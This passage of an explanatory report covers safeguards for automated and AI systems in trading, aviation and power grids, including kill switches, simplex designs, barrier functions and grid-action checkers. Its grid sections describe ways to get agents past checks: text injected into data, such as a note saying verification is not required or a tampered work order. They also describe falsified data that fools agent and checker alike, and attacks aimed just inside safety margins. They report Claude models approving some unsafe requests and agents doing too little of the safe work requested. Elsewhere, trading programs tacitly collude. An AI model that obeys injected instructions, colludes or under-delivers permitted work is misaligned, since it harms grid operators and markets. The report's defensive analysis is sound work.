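Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC had therefore required safeguards before the failure, but nobody had made sure that Knight's worked.

The fault in Knight's router is relevant to learned models because their orders pass through similar routers. A fault like it would multiply a model's orders even if all the model's predictions were right. Knight's router, as described, involved no learning, so the case is not evidence of whether learned models make more mistakes than fixed rules.

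### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Perpetual futures, a common crypto derivative, let traders bet on a coin's price without owning the coin and without an expiry date. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a price fall of roughly 10% wipes out a trader's whole stake, as it would for someone who put up $1,000 to back a $10,000 bet on a rising price. Exchanges therefore use software to close losing bets automatically, without waiting for the trader to add money. This is called liquidation.

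If the price falls too fast, the software may close the bet too late. A $1,300 loss would exceed the stake by $300. As a last resort, the exchange closes other traders' winning positions early and uses some of their profits to cover the shortfall. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes this process, auto-deleveraging, as a deterministic rule that the exchange enforces in real time because recovering the money later is often infeasible. It can hurt careful traders. If someone bets on a falling price to insure coins she owns, the exchange can close that bet and leave her coins uninsured.

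On 10 October 2025, falling prices set off a record wave of liquidations. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) puts the start at 20:50 and links it to sudden news about tariffs. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) describes the same event as a collateral depeg, meaning that assets traders had pledged as collateral fell below the value they were supposed to track. The two descriptions are compatible, because a trader's stake shrinks when the collateral loses value, even if the price of the asset they bet on has not changed.

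On the Hyperliquid exchange, auto-deleveraging closed positions with a face value of $2.047 billion that day, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Many accounts lost some or all of their positions in the five minutes from 21:16 UTC. Bitcoin fell by roughly 10–20%, while several thinly traded coins lost more than half their value.

Forced sales can push the price down and trigger more of them. If each liquidation triggers n others on average, and n is below 1, a single liquidation leads to a total of

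1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n).

With n = 0.5 the total is 2, and with n = 0.9 it is 10. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* classes the branching as subcritical, meaning n stayed below 1. In that case, liquidations can greatly enlarge a shock, but they die out unless something else keeps pushing the price down. The researchers had the detailed trading records needed for a direct measurement only for the October cascade.

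*Where does the criticality live?*, an earlier part of the same project, had to rely on indirect signs such as the number of open contracts, because Binance, another large exchange, no longer provides records of individual liquidations.

The auto-deleveraging followed fixed rules, so the event is weak evidence about how trained trading models behave. It does show that a correct prediction may not be enough to protect such a model, since one that had bet on the fall could still have lost its position to auto-deleveraging.

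### Traders that learn to hold back

Simulations give more direct evidence about learning. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) placed trading programs in an artificial market. The programs learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the market as a repeated version of a standard 1985 model. In that model, traders with private information about an asset's value trade alongside others whose orders are random, and buying pushes the price up.

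A simplified example shows why holding back can pay. Two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit that either of them buys raises the price by $1. If one buys x units and the other buys y, the first earns

x·(12 − x − y).

| Units bought | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4 | $16 | $16 |
| Both buy 3 | $18 | $18 |
| First buys 4.5, second buys 3 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

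Two competing traders each buy 4 units, because neither can gain by changing alone. Both would earn more if they each bought only 3, but either could then make a one-time gain of $2.25 by buying extra. If both then go back to buying 4 units for two rounds, each earns $16 a round instead of $18. The trader who bought extra therefore loses $4 over those rounds, more than the $2.25 gained.

Dou and colleagues found that the programs sustained profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent, through two mechanisms. In one, a price-trigger strategy, programs trade cautiously until the price indicates that another has traded too much, then trade aggressively in response. In the example, the extra purchase is revealed because the price rises by $7.50 instead of $6. This mechanism appears when random trading is too weak to hide such differences and when many investors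 trade with little regard for information about the asset's value.

In the second mechanism, over-pruning bias, a program may abandon an aggressive strategy that is profitable on average because random trades made its first few attempts lose money. When all the programs do this, they all earn more, without any threat of punishment.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement. His point matters for whether anyone has broken the law, but competition in the simulations was still weaker and the market less efficient.

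The experiment differs greatly from a real market, where a new competitor might profit by trading more aggressively than the cautious programs. The *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit the paper in July 2025.

### How much autonomy firms grant

UK financial firms use AI agents widely but rarely let them move money. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms, 105 of which answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results the regulators published on 26 October.

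| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm could report more than one level, so the shares overlap. The 2% amounts to about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within the next year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The figures are self-reported and don't represent the whole sector.

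JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Fixed-rule programs have long traded automatically, so a person does not necessarily approve every order.

The consultancy EY surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders in many sectors and found more delegation than the UK survey did. In *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 21% gave starting financial transactions as an example of what their agents do. Such transactions could be as routine as paying an invoice, so the figure does not contradict the UK survey. EY also found that 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, so about a third did not report having this basic control.

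The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, issued draft guidance in June 2026 and a final version in October. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported in June that financial firms were already using agents to detect fraud and serve customers. In the final guidance, the FSB tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

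According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB says in non-binding guidance that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm may therefore need to retest an agent's limits after connecting it to another system.

Business Quarter reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) judged that AI agents still had a limited role in the financial functions most important to stability. The FPC wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes recent incidents as further evidence that both single agents and groups of them are difficult to control. The Bank is studying the problem in Project Logos, in which AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

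Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, thinks people are unlikely to be able to approve every action an agent takes, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*. Automatic controls would therefore have to do more of the checking.

### Limits, kill switches and trading halts

The amount that a faulty program can commit depends on the size of its orders, how fast it sends them and how long someone takes to shut it off. At $50,000 an order, 100 orders a second and 10 seconds to shut off, the exposure is

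$50,000 × 100 × 10 = $50 million.

A firm usually loses only part of its exposure. Knight lost about 7% of its combined $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the same rate, the loss on a $50 million exposure would be about $3.5 million.

Halving the shut-off time halves the exposure, but a cap on total exposure works even if nobody has noticed the fault. A $2 million cap would stop this program after 40 orders, or 0.4 seconds. The cap has to count orders still waiting for a match, because otherwise the program could send hundreds more before its first trades registered.

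| Control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Order limit | Rejects orders that are too large, badly priced or apparent duplicates | Many small errors that each look normal |
| Exposure cap | Blocks new orders once total commitments reach a set amount | Bad trades below the cap |
| Kill switch | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | Trades that the exchange has already matched |
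| Price band | Prevents trades outside a range around the recent price | Losses within that range |
| Trading halt | Stops trading in one share or a whole market for a time | Debts that fall due during the halt |

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders and against orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. US stock exchanges also apply price bands to individual shares and halt trading across the whole market after very large falls.

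In the EU, the MiFID II directive and its technical standards require firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, set trading limits and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. These requirements apply whether the trading software uses machine learning or hand-written rules.

Stopping automated trading can create risks. If a firm buys shares and plans to offset them by selling futures, a kill switch that acts between the two trades leaves the firm exposed to a fall in price, and someone has to decide what to do with the shares. A halt in one market can also send sellers to another that is still open. Exchanges that trade the same shares therefore need to coordinate their halts, but crypto exchanges have no common halt.

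Banks could apply similar limits to agents' payments, such as a daily maximum or a list of permitted recipients. They could also hold the first payment to any new recipient for a few hours. This would give the user time to cancel, but it would rule out some urgent purchases.

None of these controls would detect the behaviour that Dou and colleagues found. Programs that hold back send modest orders, which are unlikely to break a size limit or trigger a halt. To find these programs, a regulator would have to study trading over a long period and estimate what profits would have been under competition.

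## How can a single AI-controlled device be kept from dangerous actions?

An exposure cap on a trading program works even if nobody has noticed that the program is faulty. Engineers protect physical devices similarly, by placing a simpler mechanism between the AI and the actuator. This mechanism still works when the AI is wrong, but how much protection it gives depends on what has failed.

Suppose a learned controller keeps a 100-litre water tank topped up by opening and closing a valve. It could make the tank overflow in at least five ways.

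| Failure | What happens at the tank |
|---|---|
| Wrong measurement | The level sensor sticks at 80 litres, so the controller keeps filling |
| Unfamiliar situation | The water pressure rises above anything in the training data, and each opening lets in more than the model predicts |
| Badly chosen objective | The developers rewarded a high water level and forgot to penalise spills |
| Late command | A slow network delays the instruction to close the valve |
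| Manipulated input | An intruder sends the controller false readings |

A more accurate model of the tank would help only with the second failure. A second sensor would help with the first and perhaps the last, but not with a controller that pursues the wrong goal.

AI agents can fail in the same ways and in some others. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point out that an agent's errors can accumulate over a long series of steps. The manipulated input can also be ordinary text. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order with instructions for a grid agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code.

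### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how a wrong measurement can combine with a badly designed rule. The software involved followed fixed rules and was not trained on data.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing compensated with a software function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight, with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the plane meets the oncoming air) too high. The plane had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight.

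Mechanics replaced the left sensor shortly before Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. According to Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*, the replacement sensor had an error of 21 degrees that nobody detected. The FAA (2020) adds that an earlier repair had left the replacement miscalibrated.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the sensor reported a high angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could stop it by pressing a switch that moved the stabiliser back, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again because the reading was still high. Each command moved the stabiliser from its current position, so the commands added up unless the pilots fully reversed every one. *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, published by the aviation trade publication Leeham News, counts 24 rounds and traces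 the repetition to one wrong condition in the code. MCAS reset itself when the pilots used the switch, but it should have reset only after the angle had fallen below the threshold.

According to Indonesia's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), the flight recorder registered a force of 103 pounds (47 kilograms) on the control column, and the crew could no longer hold their altitude. The crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

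### What a hazard analysis has to ask

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong with a device and how bad each outcome would be, so that engineers know which failures to examine more closely. Aviation uses four main levels of severity: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major, the second-lowest level.

That rating determined how much further work Boeing had to do. Only the two highest levels required a failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the effects of each part failing, and a fault tree, which traces a disaster back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. KNKT concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis would have been able to identify single points of failure such as the one in MCAS.

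The rating came from tests that were too narrow. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, but Boeing's simulator tests covered only the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees. They simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the false sensor reading that could cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that such a reading sets off. Boeing's engineers and pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully reverse each movement.

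Boeing also followed FAA guidance in assuming that a crew would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, but he did not use the switch until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. The crew on the plane's previous flight had the same fault and landed, but they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, an international panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification.

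Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists reliance on one sensor among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report. A fault tree shows why a second sensor helps and how engineers can overestimate the benefit. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. If the software acts only when two sensors agree, and the sensors fail independently, the risk falls to one flight in 10 billion. If 1% of faults affect both sensors, perhaps because one workshop miscalibrated them both, the risk is about one in 10 million. That is a hundred times lower than with one sensor, but a thousand times higher than engineers would calculate by assuming independence.

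Boeing's changes to the software, as the FAA describes them, dealt with separate faults.

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS | The software compares both sensors and does not use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could repeat its command | It acts once, then waits until the angle has returned to a low value |
| Commands could add up | The software stops moving the stabiliser while the control column still gives the pilots enough control |
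| A faulty flight computer could send wrong commands | A monitor across the two computers detects these commands and shuts them down |

The third change is the most general because it would have limited the damage from a wrong reading, a wrong reset condition or a fault nobody had thought of. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

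### Hard limits and interlocks

A hard limit restricts what a device can do, regardless of the reason for a command. Hospitals have long relied on such limits for pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers after surgery by pressing a button. If each press delivers 1 milligram of morphine and the pump then won't deliver another dose for ten minutes, the patient can get no more than 6 milligrams in an hour, however often they press. The same limit would work if an AI model controlled the button.

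Engineers have to limit the right quantity, because small actions can add up to a dangerous total. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had a limit on each movement of the stabiliser but none on the total movement. Similarly, a cap on the size of single orders would not have stopped most of the trades that the trading firm Knight Capital made by mistake in 2012. A limit on the total can also fail if a restart resets the count to zero.

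An interlock is a separate mechanism that physically prevents an action under certain conditions. The water tank could have a float that cuts power to the pump at 98 litres. The float works without software, a network connection or the level sensor, so neither a false reading nor a compromised controller affects it. Canadian regulations apply this principle to nuclear power stations by requiring safety systems to be completely separate from the systems that run the plant.

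Limits and interlocks are easy to test because they take little of the situation into account. A drug pump with a 6-milligram limit keeps that limit whether the patient could safely take 10 or is already dangerously drowsy after 3. A limit that changes with the situation requires a component that can judge the situation, and that component is harder to verify.

### The simplex design

The simplex design lets a complex controller run a system only while a simple controller could still return it to safety. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the design in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

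In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with programs that sort a list. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough for engineers to prove that it works. A much faster program may be too complex to prove correct. The system runs the fast program first, allowing it to rearrange the list but not to add, change or delete anything. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses bubble sort instead, so the answer is always correct and usually comes quickly.

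*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the Simplex design to deep learning, describes a system with three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller runs the device. It may be impossible to check whether a command to a physical device is the right one, but the system can still check whether the command would leave the device in a state from which the simple controller could recover.

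The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough for that controller to prevent the danger. Suppose the safe controller at the water tank closes the valve, which takes three seconds, and up to 2 litres a second can flow in until it is shut. As much as 6 litres could enter after the switch. If the monitor checks the level once a second, another 2 litres could enter between checks. To keep the tank from exceeding 100 litres, the monitor therefore has to switch whenever a check shows 92 litres or more.

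If engineers could prove only that the valve closes within ten seconds, the monitor would have to hand over at 78 litres, even if the valve really takes three. The complex controller can operate only in conditions from which the backup is certified to recover, so an overly cautious proof restricts it more than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main limit of the design.

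Sha's main example from practice is the flight controls of the Boeing 777. The normal controller was new and complex. The secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years, and the plane should always fly within the range that those older rules can keep stable. The hardware is also varied, with three parallel channels that each have three different makes of processor, according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

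Three copies of the same learned controller would give much less protection. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a simplex design for teams of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about several units failing from one cause is a software fault present in every identical copy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar point about learned software and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead of duplicates.

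Sha sets three conditions for the simple part. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it, it must always run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers have assumed could occur. The second condition is easy to break by accident. If a learned model and its simple backup share a processor, a model that takes too long to compute can delay the backup.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats safeguards that act during operation as a practical complement to testing, since complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. The simplex design is popular partly because it requires verifying only the backup, the monitor and the switch between the controllers.

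### Safety filters and barrier functions

A simplex monitor takes control away from the AI completely. A safety filter can instead change a command by just enough to make it safe, and then let the AI continue. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, written h, which measures the distance to danger. It is positive in safe states and zero at the edge. For a device that acts in steps, the filter allows a command only if

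h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the remaining distance a single step may use up.

Suppose the tank holds 90 of its 100 litres, so that h is 10, and γ is 0.2. The next value of h has to be at least 8. If the controller asks for 5 litres, h would fall to 5, so the filter cuts the inflow to 2 litres. At the next step h is 8 and the filter allows 1.6 litres. After n steps the space left is at least

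10 × 0.8ⁿ litres,

which gets ever smaller but never reaches zero. The tank cannot overflow, whatever the controller asks for, as long as the readings are right and the valve obeys.

The value of γ sets how cautious the filter is. Filling the tank from 90 litres to 99 takes 11 steps with γ = 0.2 and four with γ = 0.5.

The rule can tolerate some error in the filter's model of the tank. If the valve lets in 20% more water than the model predicts, each step uses up 24% of the remaining space instead of 20%, and the tank still doesn't overflow. Each new reading includes the extra water, so the filter allows less in at the next step.

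Late readings are more dangerous, as they were for the room-temperature controller. If each reading arrives one step late, a filter with γ = 0.5 lets the tank overflow at the third step, while one with γ = 0.2 does not.

The filter needs only a subtraction for a tank with one valve, but for a robot with many motors it has to search at every step for the safe command closest to the one the AI requested. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can cause chattering, in which the commands flip rapidly back and forth. This can happen when the AI keeps requesting commands that move the device towards a limit and the filter keeps correcting them, and it can wear out a motor or a valve.

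### A filter with a false reading

In another case, the level sensor reads 4 litres low, so it shows 90 litres when the tank holds 94. The controller again requests 5 litres at every step.

| Step | Inflow the filter allows | Reading afterwards | True volume afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 93.6 | 97.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 94.9 | 98.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 95.9 | 99.9 |
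| 5 | 0.8 | 96.7 | 100.7 |

The filter approves an inflow at every step, and the tank overflows at the fifth. The filter's calculation is correct each time, and the AI's forecast of the level would match it. The error in the readings does more harm than the faulty valve because every later reading has the same error, so none of them shows how little space is left.

If engineers know that the sensor is never off by more than 4 litres, they can set the limit at 96 litres instead of 100. That works, but it wastes 4 litres of capacity whenever the sensor is accurate, and it fails if the error grows to 5 litres. The float switch at 98 litres would have stopped the pump during the third step because it does not rely on the sensor.

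### TwinGridShield

In two 2026 studies on simulated electricity grids, an AI agent proposes an action and a separate program decides whether to allow it.

In TwinGridShield, the agent has no direct access to equipment. It can only submit a few kinds of command, such as opening a line, changing a generator's output or cutting off some customers. The program checks that the command is in the correct form, then applies it to a digital copy of the grid and calculates where the electricity would flow. It releases the command only if the grid would stay connected and every line, generator and power cut would stay within its limits. Otherwise it blocks the command and passes the case, with a list of the limits the command would have broken, to a human operator or a certified controller.

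Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a small standard grid with 14 buses. A random command generator stood in for the AI. In 500 trials simulating an agent under attack, it proposed 421 unsafe actions. A format check let all 421 through because each command was correctly written. A filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through, and it blocked no safe commands in 500 trials without an attack. Its check took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases.

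The perfect score mainly shows that the program follows its own rules, because the same model of the grid was used both to judge which actions were unsafe and to choose which ones to release. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a second experiment, in which the program's data were wrong, as the main test of robustness.

| Largest error in the data | Unsafe actions released when customers' demand is misread | Unsafe actions released when lines can carry less than recorded |
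|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand varied at random from place to place and partly cancelled out. Errors in line capacity were all in the same direction, as they might be if a hot summer reduced what every line could carry. The simulation also left out voltage, outdated maps of the network and attacks spread over several steps.

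### When the checker sees what the AI sees

Xia (2026) asks in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* what happens when someone falsifies the data that an agent and its checker share. The setting is a local grid with many solar installations. Their power raises the voltage nearby, so the operator sometimes limits how much they may export. An agent asks to relax those limits, and a checking program estimates whether the voltage would stay below 1.05 times its normal value.

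Suppose the true voltage is 1.040 and the request would raise it by 0.015, to an unsafe 1.055. If false data from the solar systems make the voltage look like 1.030, the checker predicts 1.045 and approves the request. The agent reaches the same conclusion from the same false data, so its agreement with the checker is not further evidence that the request is safe.

Grid operators already use statistical tests for bad data, which look for measurements that contradict each other. These tests work poorly on local grids, which have few measurements to compare. If almost nothing else measures the conditions around a solar installation, there is little data to contradict a false report from it.

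Xia's alternative uses evidence that does not come from the solar systems' data. The checker reads a few customers' electricity meters through a separate channel, adds the predicted voltage rise to each reading, and refuses the request if any result is above the limit. In the example, a meter reads about 1.040, so the checker predicts 1.055 and refuses. It chooses the meters where the action should have the largest effect rather than relying on the estimated voltages, which an attacker could use to steer the choice. Finally, it can apply a quarter or half of the request and compare the grid's response with the prediction.

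The tests covered 1,654 cases on a simulated 123-bus grid with 26 solar systems. All the cases were deliberately close to the voltage limit. The attacker could falsify everything the solar systems reported.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the grid and a test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
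| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the solar systems for new readings | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

Safety margins did badly because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it, while legitimate requests still face the full restriction. The meter check's 22% rejection rate for safe requests is also high, but those requests were all within 1% of the limit, and most were much closer. The check almost never rejects safe requests further from the limit.

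How the checker used the meter readings mattered as much as having them. When Xia fed the same readings into the program that estimates the state of the whole grid, the false data largely outweighed them. When both methods were set to reject a similar share of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the check that used the readings directly approved 8%.

The independent check also had weaknesses. It first predicted the rise in voltage partly from the solar systems' own reports, and an attack designed to exploit this got 87% of unsafe requests through. To fix this, Xia replaced those reports with the operator's own commands. Attacks aimed at the improved version still got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the estimator that included the meters.

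Ordinary mistakes in the operator's records were also hard to catch. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the meters and the trial step together reduced unsafe approvals from 42% to 12%. The same records also list each meter's phase, so the new evidence was not fully independent of the error.

Xia then used three of Anthropic's Claude models as the agent. They had access to the meters and usually read them without being told to. None approved an unsafe request in full because of false data alone. When a note in the data said verification was not required, Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading any meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 was not misled. A compulsory check outside the agent stopped all three approvals.

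In a later experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could use the full checking program as a tool, and they did so in 93–100% of cases. Making it compulsory did not reduce the number of violations, almost all of which the checker had missed. A compulsory check still has an advantage because it does not depend on later models also using the checker when it is optional. These results cover one simulated grid and one family of models, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

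### Imperfect models and too much caution

Every method that predicts what a device will do relies on a model of the device, and devices change over time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that a formally verified controller can behave unsafely in practice if its model leaves out wear and tear or the way components affect each other. A proof based on a new valve may not hold for the same valve after ten years of limescale buildup. Engineers can periodically repeat the measurements used in the proof, or run a small trial step as Xia's checker does.

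A learned system also needs to recognise when its situation has become unfamiliar. Al-Refai and colleagues cite ISO 21448, an international standard for vehicles that emphasises defining the conditions in which a system is meant to work, detecting when it has left them and then moving to a safe fallback. Detection is the hardest step. A sensor can measure heavy rain, but it is much less clear how a system would detect that a motorway lane has been closed in an unusual way.

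Engineers can respond to this uncertainty with wider margins, but Xia's table shows that this can lead to a check that rejects every request near the limit. Such a check is safe in a narrow sense, but it is useless for the decisions it was built to help with and gives operators a reason to bypass it. The agents were also cautious. In safe cases with accurate data and no compulsory check, they carried out only 68–76% of the requested increase in solar export, while a simple script using Xia's checker carried out 96%.

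### When doing nothing is dangerous

TwinGridShield responds to an unsafe command by doing nothing, which is safe only if the grid is already safe. In the experiment with wrong data, Rafy left out the trials in which the grid was in danger before the agent acted, so the results are little evidence of how TwinGridShield works in emergencies.

A program that releases only actions with a fully safe result could block helpful actions in an emergency. Suppose a power line is carrying 120% of its rated power and an agent proposes a change that would reduce this to 105%. The program would block the change because the line would still be over its limit, and the line would stay at 120%.

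The barrier condition handles this case better. If h is 100 minus the load in per cent, it starts at −20, and with γ = 0.2 its next value must be at least −16. The proposed change passes because it raises h to −5, while doing nothing fails because h stays at −20. The condition can therefore require a device to move away from danger, as well as slow its approach, provided that some available action is strong enough to meet it.

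Switching off when sensors disagree raises a similar problem. When its two sensors disagree, the repaired 737 MAX can stop using MCAS because the pilots can fly without it. A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is right. A device that has to keep running needs at least three, so that it can use the middle reading. If the tank's sensors show 90, 94 and 94.2 litres, the device uses 94, and the faulty reading of 90 has almost no effect as long as the other two sensors are right.

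A single fallback may also not suit every situation. Jäger and colleagues gave a mobile robot several backup controllers and let it switch between them as conditions changed, which gave the learned controller more freedom to act. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. A similar choice of fallbacks could have helped Baidu's taxis when they stalled in Wuhan.

A ventilator needs limits on both sides, since too little air is as dangerous as too much. Suppose a learned controller is allowed to set between 10 and 30 breaths a minute. Zero is outside that range, so the filter that checks the controller's commands can never respond to a doubtful one by stopping the machine. If the blood-oxygen sensor fails, the ventilator can fall back to a steady 16 breaths a minute, a rate that a clinician chose in advance and that doesn't depend on the missing reading. That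 rate becomes less suitable as the patient's condition changes, so someone still has to check the patient.

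## Can people supervise AI that acts faster or in greater numbers than they can?

A clinician who supervises a ventilator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. If these steps take n, u, d and a seconds, and harm comes T seconds after the first sign of trouble, she can prevent it only when

n + u + d + a < T.

She also needs readings that reveal the problem and the authority to override the machine. Without them, extra time doesn't help.

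### How much time each arrangement leaves

Suppose an AI system runs the cooling of a chemical reactor. The operator needs 20 seconds to notice an alert, 90 to understand it, 30 to decide and 20 to act, for a total of 160 seconds.

| Arrangement | Time available | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: the AI proposes a new temperature setting and waits | 10 minutes before the proposal is out of date | The operator answers with more than seven minutes to spare |
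| Veto: the AI will open a valve unless the operator objects | 60 seconds | The valve opens while the operator is still working out why |
| Emergency takeover: the cooling fails and the reactor overheats | 180 seconds | The operator succeeds with 20 seconds to spare, if nothing distracts her |

Requiring a person's approval before an AI acts is usually the safest arrangement when people respond slowly, because a late answer only delays the action. It becomes dangerous when the delay causes harm. If the AI acts unless someone vetoes the action, designers can set the time limit to match how long people take to respond. In an emergency, the time available depends on how fast events unfold, and people may need longer than designers expect, as pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did.

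### Bainbridge's argument

Automation can also make each of the four steps slower. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this case about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She starts by observing that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Someone who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner. Because the takeover comes when something has gone wrong, it also requires more skill than normal operation.

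Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Someone who has to take over immediately must act on much less information.

Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But operators may not notice if the alarm breaks. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

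A controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller might open its valve from 40% to 60% and then to 100% to keep the temperature at 70 °C. An operator who watches only the temperature sees no problem until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor for unusual changes like these and make their own failures obvious.

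The operator's hardest task is to check the decisions of a computer installed because it decides better or faster than people. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task" and says people can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable overall. For people to check more closely, the computer would have to use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Learned models make such checking harder.

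Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most spending on training operators. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She says engineers should not build a process if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

The paper draws on earlier studies of plant operators and attention and reports no new experiment. It gives good reasons to expect people to lose skill, but it can't show how much a particular group will lose or how quickly.

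### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Some of the best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

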